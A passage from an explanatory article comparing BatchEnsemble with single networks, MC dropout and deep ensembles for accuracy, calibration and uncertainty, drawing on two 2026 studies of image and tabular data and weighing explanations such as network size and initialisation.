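where ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate matrices have 1,048,576 weights in total, while BatchEnsemble needs 266,240. All members can also run together in one batch.

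Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) found in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* that BatchEnsemble behaved much like a single network on images. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, used four members or four dropout passes, and averaged the results over five seeds. The corrupted images were at the highest severity.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE | SVHN AUROC | Parameters | Training time |
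|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 55.8% | 0.323 | 0.893 | 11.17 million | 15 min |
| MC dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.884 | 11.17 million | 18 min |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.924 | 44.71 million | 75 min |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 54.7% | 0.308 | 0.888 | 11.22 million | 61 min |

BatchEnsemble's ECE is within 0.015 of the single network's on both clean and corrupted images, and it is no better at detecting house numbers. Its members hardly disagree, with an average mutual information of 0.010 on house numbers, compared with 0.277 for the deep ensemble. BatchEnsemble saves memory but little training time, because Zamyatin and colleagues showed every image to every member. Splitting each batch among the members would be faster, but each member would see only a quarter of the images in each pass through the data.

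In small fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the BatchEnsemble members gave almost identical predictions, even on pictures of clothing, and their weights pointed in nearly the same direction. The deep ensemble's members differed from one another in both their predictions and the direction of their weights.

One proposed mathematical explanation for the similar predictions of BatchEnsemble's members is that they can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight combinations open to separate networks. This restriction alone doesn't imply similar predictions. If some entries of the scaling vectors $r_i$ and $s_i$ were zero, for example, each member could switch off different parts of the shared network and compute a very different function. The experiments are better evidence than the proof, but they used smaller networks and shorter training than the 2020 paper, which reported better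 results.

Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for tabular data and time series. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, they tested ten-member ensembles on five tabular datasets and two time series, and BatchEnsemble roughly matched deep ensembles on prediction error, calibration and selective prediction. On shifted California housing data, both methods had an error of about 0.18, compared with 0.54 for a single network and MC dropout.

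BatchEnsemble's members did disagree in that test. The epistemic part of their variance rose from 0.001 to 0.073 under the shift, while the deep ensemble's rose to 0.386. Some of the other ties are weak evidence because the datasets are small. For example, the diabetes data has 442 rows, so a test set of one fifth has fewer than 90.

Blørstad and colleagues suggest that the way convolutional networks share parameters may prevent BatchEnsemble from learning different members. But as they point out, this doesn't explain the MNIST result, since that network had no convolutions.

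Network size is another possible explanation, and it would also account for the MNIST result. Judging by the parameter counts, between 39% and 60% of BatchEnsemble's parameters belong to individual members in the tabular classification networks, compared with about 7% in the MNIST network and 0.4% in the ResNet-18. Members with so few parameters of their own may be unable to differ much.

The starting values may also matter. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the entries of the members' vectors from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so two members' weights start with a cosine similarity of about 0.64, where 1 means the same direction. Blørstad and colleagues appear to have used random signs, which give an expected similarity of 0. Neither study varied network size and starting values together or included a DUM, so it remains unclear whether BatchEnsemble or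 SNGP is the better substitute for a deep ensemble on any of these tasks.
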